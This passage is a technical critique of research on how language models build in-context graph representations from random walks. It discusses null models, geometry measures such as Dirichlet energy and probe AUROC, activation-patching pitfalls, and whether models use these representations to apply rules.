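The simplest remedy is to choose the layer, window and components using a few placements of the words, then test that choice on new placements. If this isn't possible, the experimenter can repeat the whole search on data with shuffled labels and compare the best result from the real data with the best result from each shuffle. This automatically accounts for the similarity between layers.

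### Choosing a null model

A null model shows what the measurement would give without the structure in question. Each one rules out different explanations.

| Comparison | What good real results rule out | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled node labels | Chance agreement with the graph | Word meanings, drift, neighbour mixing |
| New placements of the words | A lucky match between word meanings and the graph | Drift, neighbour mixing |
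| Same words in random order | Structure from training, such as the calendar | Drift, neighbour mixing |
| One round of neighbour mixing | Copying from the preceding word alone | Drift, repeated averaging |

To shuffle the labels, the experimenter keeps the class means fixed and assigns the words to the graph's nodes at random. If 4 of 999 shuffles score at least as well as the true labels, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. The test is limited for small rings. Five words can form only 12 different rings, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/12, or about 0.08. With seven words, it is about 0.003.

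Shuffling can't rule out neighbour mixing because mixing depends on the same edges that the real analysis uses. The toy model in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* would pass a shuffle test easily.

New placements show whether a result depends on particular words, and Lepori and colleagues used 1,000 of them to test the models' predictions. Averaged curves can hide failures, so it also helps to report how many placements gave a ring. If the experimenter fixed the plot in advance, the probability of seven words forming an exact ring by chance in each of two independent placements would be 1 in 129,600.

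The random-order baseline works as it would for the reordered week. Subtracting the baseline's class means from the real ones also removes what a word contributes regardless of its neighbours. Each word could instead be run through the model alone, but its vector would then also differ from the real ones because of its position and the missing text.

The experimenter can also build a neighbour-mixing model from the random-order text's vectors. This means adding a multiple of the average vector of the words that preceded each word in the real prompt to that word's vector. The right multiple is unknown because it depends on how strongly the attention heads copy, so the comparison should cover a range of values. It should also use the same window and the same number of occurrences as the real analysis.

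### What the measures reward

Researchers measure how well vectors match a graph in several ways, and a good score can mean different things. The values below are calculated for a ring of ten nodes in the full space, not measured from a language model. For the two mixing models, the starting vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another.

| Arrangement | Energy divided by all pairwise distances | Distance correlation | Adjacency score (AUROC) |
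|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect circle | 0.038 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| One round of mixing, walk | 0.091 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| One round of mixing, random pairs | 0.139 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Two clumps of five consecutive words | 0.080 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Shuffled labels, on average | 0.222 | 0 | 0.50 |

The table omits raw Dirichlet energy because it depends on the vectors' length and reaches a perfect score of zero if they all collapse to one point. Park and colleagues argue that their plots and the model's accuracy rule out such a collapse, but the energy could still fall because the vectors move closer together without changing their arrangement.

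Standardising the vectors prevents this and gives a collapse an infinitely bad score, but Park and colleagues attribute their noisier curves to it. Dividing each dimension by its own standard deviation makes dimensions that are almost all noise count as much as the rest. Dividing every dimension by the same number avoids that problem.

Lepori and colleagues' version, in the table's first column of scores, also needs the squared distances between all pairs. On a circle of radius 1, each of the ten neighbouring pairs has a squared distance of 2 − 2cos 36° = 0.382, for a total of 3.82. The squared distances for two, three, four and five steps are 1.382, 2.618, 3.618 and 4. There are ten pairs at each separation except five steps, which has only five pairs. The total for all 45 pairs is

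10 × (0.382 + 1.382 + 2.618 + 3.618) + 5 × 4 = 100,

so the score is 3.82/100 = 0.038. With shuffled labels, the ten edges are a random selection from the 45 pairs, and the average score is 10/45 = 0.222, whatever shape the vectors form.

If all the words are at one point, this measure is undefined rather than giving a perfect score. But it can still give the wrong shape a good score. Two clumps of five words score 0.080, better than one round of mixing, although the words within each clump have no order. A ring flattened onto a single wave scores 0.038, the same as a perfect circle.

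The measure can also distinguish some real results from simple copying. With ideal starting vectors, one round of mixing can't produce a score below 0.082 on a ring of ten, however strong the copying is. A lower score would have to come from repeated averaging or some other process. A score of 0.14 from a list of random pairs would be no better than the score from copying at half strength, even if the plot showed a tidy ring. In the mixed-graph study, a visible ring scored even worse.

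The adjacency score comes from *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, which trains a linear probe to project the words' vectors into two dimensions (four for a torus) so that neighbours are close together. The predicted probability that words u and v are neighbours is σ(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²), where z_u and z_v are the projected vectors, β is a fitted number and σ is the logistic function. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a random pair of neighbours gets a higher probability than a random pair of non-neighbours. The table reports the same score computed directly from distances, without training a probe.

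The probe was trained on 500 samples and scored on separate ones, so it couldn't score well by memorising. When random Gaussian vectors replaced the activations, it scored about 0.5. This baseline shows that the probe doesn't find structure in pure noise, but it doesn't mix neighbours' vectors. On a ring of ten, with vectors mixed along a walk, even an untrained random projection into two dimensions would score about 0.74. A baseline with mixed vectors would therefore be more informative than one with pure noise.

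The same paper gives a way to compare whole planes. If Π and Π′ are the projections onto two subspaces of dimension r, their overlap is tr(ΠΠ′)/r, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the coordinate lists of ten words, the average overlap by chance is 2/9, or 0.22. Park and colleagues' cosines of 0.942 and 0.930 for the ring imply an overlap of at least 0.88 with the predicted plane. This is strong evidence against chance, but not against neighbour mixing, which ideally gives an overlap of exactly 1 on a ring.

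A perfect circle has a distance correlation slightly below 1 because straight-line distances grow more slowly than the number of steps around the ring. One round of mixing scores about 0.8, even though all pairs of words at least three steps apart are the same distance apart. Most of that score comes from the nearest pairs.

Leaving out the nearest pairs would make the test much more demanding. After one round of mixing, distances stop increasing at three steps, and each further round moves this point out by two steps. If distances on a ring of 50 words still increased between 15 and 20 steps, a single round of mixing could not explain it. Words 18 steps apart would need at least nine rounds to share any of their neighbours' vectors. The experiment should use random pairs and several prompts, because slow drift can also make distances increase over a long range.

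## Whether the model uses the geometry

Park and colleagues tested whether a model uses the geometry by moving words to different places on a graph and checking what the model predicted next. Other researchers have similarly moved vectors along a list.

### Moving a word to another node

Park and colleagues edited the hidden representation of the last word in the text, replacing only its coordinates on the leading principal components with those of another word's class mean, computed over the last 200 tokens. If the last word was *apple* and the target was *fig*, the edit succeeded when the model then predicted a neighbour of *fig*. They generated 1,000 random texts and, for each one, made the edit with every other node as the target. The table gives the share of cases in which the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the target.

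| Edit | Ring | Square grid | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two components | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Three components | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Random vector | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Changing two coordinates out of thousands redirects most predictions on the ring and the grid. Park and colleagues conclude that the principal components have some causal role but don't fully explain the predictions.

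They also report how often a neighbour of the target was among the top three predictions, and the neighbours' total probability. For the hexagonal lattice with two components, the printed values are 0.32 and 0.69 respectively, which can't both be right. A word on this lattice has at most three neighbours. If none of them is in the top three, they can share at most half of the probability, so the average total can't exceed 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66. The two numbers were probably swapped.

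The ring's baseline of 0.20 is also surprising. A model that always predicted a true neighbour of the last word would score 0.11, because each of those neighbours is linked to only one of the nine possible targets. Spreading probability evenly over all ten words would give 0.20. The baseline is probably this high because the list of pairs ended with a complete pair, so any word could come next.

### A position or a label

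The edit would succeed if the model used the coordinates as a position on a map and predicted nearby words, but also if the coordinates only identified the word. In the second case, the later layers would process *apple* as *fig*, and an induction circuit would look up what had followed *fig* earlier in the text.

Copying the third component along with PC1 and PC2 raised the success rate from 0.61 to 0.77. This favours the label explanation over the map, because we would expect such a gain if each extra coordinate made the target easier to recognise. In an ideal ring, PC1 and PC2 contain the whole circle, so a third coordinate should add nothing to a word's position. The map could explain the gain only if the ring extended into the third component.

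The edit may also raise the neighbours' probability more directly. In the neighbour-mixing model, each principal direction is a weighted sum of the words' own vectors. Moving a word to the opposite side of a ring of ten adds 0.72 times the target's vector and 0.59 times the vector of each of its neighbours. If later layers raise a word's probability when its vector is added, the neighbours become more likely without a map or a lookup.

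If this explanation is right, the target itself should gain even more than its neighbours, which is easy to check. On the ring with two components, the top prediction was a neighbour of the target 61% of the time, and the top three included one 91% of the time. If many of the other 39% of top predictions were the target itself, the direct route would be a good explanation. Park and colleagues do not report how often this happened. They call their method rudimentary and say that other vectors probably carry richer information, for example about neighbouring nodes.

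They also don't state which layer they edited. In a late layer, the vector may already contain the next prediction. Patching between a grid and a ring has the same problem. In both cases, testing links that never occur in the text would help distinguish a map from a lookup.

### Effects that the edit itself creates

Another risk of changing part of a vector is that the edit can change the model's output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed.

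Their smallest example is a network with one input x and three hidden units, which take the values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third unit carries the input to the output.

Suppose the input is 1, and we patch in the value from an input of 5 along the diagonal between the first two units. The patch adds 2 to each of them, which changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has used the variation in the first unit to activate the second, which makes it look as if the diagonal stores the input.

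Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives some milk to someone, so the model should continue with *Mary*. They searched the activations inside one MLP for a direction that, when patched, would make the model prefer *John*. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Values above 100% mean the preference reversed on average.

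| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| All of the MLP's activations | −8% |
| The direction they found in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction, after a similar removal | 127.5% |

Makelov and colleagues found that patching the direction in the MLP had a large effect, even though replacing all of the MLP's activations did not have the intended effect. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when they removed its disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect after a similar removal, although the removed part still had a small effect when patched alone (13.9%). They argue that patches in the residual stream are less likely to mislead.

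In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. They applied the same test to the small network's third unit, which does carry the input. Removing the disconnected part lowered the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so a genuine direction seemed to fail the test.

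However, this result depends on the length of the remaining vector, which Wu and colleagues left at 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a vector of length one, and rescaling the remaining vector to that length brings the output back to 5. The misleading diagonal also gives 5 after rescaling. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, though it doesn't reject the genuine one.

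Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a component that consistently shifts the preference halfway can matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself.

The ring experiment avoids the simplest version of this problem. Principal components of the class means contain only directions in which those means differ, so they can't include a part that is the same for every word, like the second hidden unit. PCA also selects directions by variance, not by their effect on the output. But the edited vector combines the leading coordinates of *fig* with everything else from *apple*. The model may never produce that combination itself, so its response may not show how it normally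 uses the coordinates.

### Predicting the next word after a delay

A model might use the geometry to continue a walk but not for any other task. Lepori and colleagues call a representation flexibly deployable if it plays a causal role in contexts other than the one that produced it. They began by changing the context very slightly.

Chat models receive text divided into turns, with a few formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. Lepori and colleagues placed the walk either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had already written it. The model could simply continue a walk in its reply, but when the walk was in the user's message, the formatting tokens came between the last word of the walk and the prediction.

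All four models reliably predicted valid neighbours when they continued a walk in their own reply, but did poorly when the walk was in the user's message. The geometry was about as good in both cases, if anything slightly better in the user's message. The gap in prediction remained with longer texts of 1,500 tokens.

A clear grid in the activations therefore does not guarantee good predictions a few tokens later. The copying account also predicts this result. An induction head at the final position matches the current token to its earlier occurrences, and that token is now a formatting marker instead of the last word of the walk. To answer correctly, the model must first retrieve the last word and then look up its neighbours.

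### Applying a rule to the grid

Lepori and colleagues then tested whether models could use the layout for a new task. The prompt contained a walk, followed by pairs of words that illustrated a rule such as "two steps down", which the model had to apply to a new word. The researchers never stated the rule, since "down" has no fixed meaning on a grid that can be rotated or reflected. Most prompts had ten example pairs, but those for the two-step rule on the four-by-four grid had six because only eight such pairs exist.

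The open models mostly failed. Their best grid results were about 40%, on the one-step and two-step rules for the four-by-four grid. They also struggled with a rule for the five-by-five grid that combined two steps down with one step across.

Guessing can account for part of an accuracy of 40%. For the one-step rule, a model can pick a random neighbour of the word in question, because the walk contains every link between neighbours. Lepori and colleagues calculated how often such guesses would be correct.

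| Graph | Guessing a random neighbour |
|---|---|
| 16-word line | 53.3% |
| 25-word line | 52.1% |
| 4 × 4 grid | 33.3% |
| 5 × 5 grid | 31.2% |

The two-step rule has a different shortcut. On the four-by-four grid, the six example pairs use 12 of the 16 words, and the question uses a thirteenth. No word occurs in two pairs, so a model could get 33% accuracy by ruling out those 13 words and guessing among the other three. Choosing whichever of the three is the fewest steps from the question's word would raise this to about 45%, without using direction. So an accuracy of 40% doesn't show that a model has applied the rule to a map.

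To check whether the rule itself was too hard, Lepori and colleagues put every word's coordinates in the prompt. Some models then scored above 75% on the four-by-four grid. These models could evidently infer the rule from the examples, so their main difficulty was getting the layout from the walk. But a model given the coordinates can also solve the task without having a grid in its hidden representations, by finding a word's coordinates in the text, adding two to one of them and finding the word at the new coordinates.

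They also found that the vectors of the words in the example pairs had a higher normalised Dirichlet energy than the vectors of the same words in the walk, so the grid hadn't fully carried over to the part of the prompt where the model needed it. Neighbour mixing would explain this too, because each word in the examples follows a label such as "Input" instead of a neighbour on the graph, which leaves a previous-token head no neighbour to copy.

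Accuracy remained poor even when Lepori and colleagues repeated the task three times within one prompt. Each round had a 500-word walk and three example pairs, and the words kept the same places on a five-by-five grid throughout.

### Reasoning models from 2025

Lepori and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They gave the models walks of 1,500 words, or 1,500 pairs for lines, and allowed the Gemini models up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning.

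Some of the models did fairly well with one-step and two-step rules on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models were close to perfect when the prompt gave the coordinates, so they too could learn the rule. Most of the reasoning models were also good at predicting the next word of a walk, even on grids.

When Lepori and colleagues asked the Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk, the answers often but not always mentioned a grid of the right size. Any such answer counted as correct, even if the model couldn't place the words on the grid. Telling the models the grid's size, and that the examples mapped one position to another, improved their accuracy on the rule task but didn't make it perfect.

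Cutting the written reasoning to 128 tokens generally lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but removing it sometimes made Gemini 2.5 Flash much more accurate. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash may then have relied on its hidden representations instead of faulty written steps. They couldn't test this because they had no access to those representations.

### Demonstrations from other worlds

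In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues replied that models can do better if the prompt first shows them how to use a walk. They call each placement of words on a graph a world. Each demonstration consists of a walk in one world, example pairs for the two-step rule and a solved question. The final question always comes from a new world, so the model can't copy its answer from a demonstration. Lepori and colleagues, by contrast, had kept every word in the same place across their three rounds.

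Matsutani and colleagues tested models on five graphs labelled with fruit names, using 0 to 32 demonstrations and 300 test questions per graph. They excluded questions whose answer appeared exactly two positions before or after the word in question, because a model could find those answers by counting along the text. Demonstrations improved the accuracy of all three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, on every graph, though the gains levelled off as the number of demonstrations grew. Accuracy also improved when the demonstrations used different graphs from the question.

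Much of the improvement came from eliminating candidates. The Qwen3 models did almost as well when the researchers shuffled the walk in the final question, which destroys the information about links. On the four-by-four grid and its triangular version, models given more demonstrations more often chose one of the three words that the examples had not ruled out.

Among the answers that were one of these three words, accuracy was above 33%, so elimination can't fully explain the results. The improvement was modest for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and much larger for closed models. But to show that a model has learned the direction of the rule, accuracy should exceed the roughly 45% that closeness alone would give.

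The closed models were GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, which had to answer with little or no written reasoning. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations. Shuffling the final walk clearly lowered these models' accuracy. This is good evidence that they used the links in the walk, but it doesn't show how they stored them.

### A representation that moves

Matsutani and colleagues then tested what demonstrations changed inside the open models. They used linear probes to find a plane where neighbouring words are close together, and the probes worked about equally well with and without demonstrations. At layer 20 of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the probes' adjacency score on the four-by-four grid was 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16. The Dirichlet energy also stayed about the same. Demonstrations therefore improved the answers without making the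 graph easier to decode.

The plane itself changed. The table gives the overlap between the planes the probes found, averaged over five training runs. An overlap of 1 means two planes are identical.

| Layer (of 36) | 0 and 16 demonstrations | 16 and 32 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 36 | 0.19 | 0.88 |

The researchers describe the shift as nearly orthogonal to the original plane. The average displacement of the words' vectors is nearly orthogonal to it, but so is almost any direction in a space with 2,560 dimensions. Moving all the vectors the same distance in the same direction also leaves the distances between them unchanged. The overlaps are more informative, and they show only a partial move. An overlap of 0.19 corresponds to a typical angle of about 64°, while two random planes in this space would have an overlap of about 0.001.

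A probe trained on prompts without demonstrations still worked to some extent on prompts with 16. At the last layer it scored 0.66, compared with 0.74 for a probe trained on 16-demonstration prompts and 0.5 for guessing.

These planes may represent something other than the grid that appears in a plot of PC1 and PC2. Each probe has to work for new placements of the words, but jackransome found that the grid's leading plane is mostly specific to one placement.

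Drift along the text could produce a good score. The walks contain only 48 to 80 words, so each of the 16 words occurs about three to five times, too few to even out the words' average positions. Neighbour mixing could do the same, and the random-vector baseline rules out neither explanation.

### Erasing the plane

To test whether the models use these planes, Matsutani and colleagues erased the differences between words within them. They did this for every word of the final walk, at the output of every layer. Because one round left much of the graph decodable, they trained a new probe and repeated the procedure 20 times. As a control, they made changes of equal size in random directions perpendicular to the probe's plane. Matching the size makes this a better control than removing a random subspace.

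They then measured how much each erasure reduced the log probability of the correct answer. The table shows their results averaged over three Qwen3 models and five graphs.

| Erased directions | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the probes | 0.085 | 0.083 |
| Random | 0.176 | 0.062 |

Erasing the probes' directions does slightly more damage than erasing random ones when the prompt has 16 demonstrations, and less when it has none. Adding the demonstrations increased the relative damage in all 15 combinations of model and graph, and the increase was statistically significant in 12. Matsutani and colleagues take this as evidence that demonstrations make the models rely more on the representation.

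The averages suggest a weaker conclusion, because the damage from erasing the probes' directions hardly changed. The difference grew because random erasure became less harmful in all 15 combinations. Demonstrations may simply have made the models less sensitive to any disturbance. Even with 16 demonstrations, erasing the probes' directions did more damage than random erasure in only nine of the 15 combinations. The damage was also small, since a reduction of 0.083 lowers the probability of the correct answer by about 8%.

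The paper's main figure makes the effect look larger by showing the fall in probability as a share of the original. On this measure, the difference between the two erasures in the smallest Qwen3 rose from −0.49 to 1.25 on the four-by-four grid. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so a difference above 1 means that random erasure raised this measure of performance on average. Questions with an original probability near zero can strongly affect such averages.

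The models could still have used the graph despite the small effect, because erasure left some information about it in place. After 20 rounds of erasure, new probes still scored about 0.68 at layer 20 and 0.69 at the last layer with 16 demonstrations.

Other measurements fit the view that demonstrations help the models connect the walk with the rule. With more demonstrations, the words in the example pairs had lower normalised energy, meaning their vectors followed the graph more closely. In the middle and later layers, attention from the final position also shifted from the examples towards the walk. These are correlations, and a model that had only become better at looking up words in the walk would also attend to it more.

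Matsutani and colleagues found that demonstrations from other worlds also improved results on visual puzzles, web tasks and the board game Othello. They didn't test whether the geometry played a role in these tasks. They acknowledge that greater use of the representation is only one of several causes of the gains in graph tracing.

### What "inert" can still mean

Lepori and colleagues define a representation as inert only with respect to a particular context. Changing the leading components in Llama-3.1-8B while it continues a walk changes its predictions, so they are not inert in that context, though they may affect predictions by identifying words rather than by serving as a map. They may still be inert when the same model has to apply a rule.

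For the rule task, the evidence that the model does not use the representation also has gaps. Lepori and colleagues inferred this from poor answers and weaker geometry in the examples, not from an intervention on the representation. In the erasure experiment without demonstrations, erasing random directions had a larger effect than erasing the probes' directions in 14 of 15 cases. This supports their view, but only for the planes that the probes found. The erasure may have left the grid specific to each arrangement of words largely intact.

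A stronger test would apply Park and colleagues' edit to the rule task, giving the word in question another word's coordinates and checking whether the answer moves to the place two steps from the word's new position. This test needs a model that solves the task by more than elimination and whose activations researchers can edit. In Matsutani and colleagues' experiments, the closed models gave the clearest evidence of using the walk, but outside researchers can't edit their activations.
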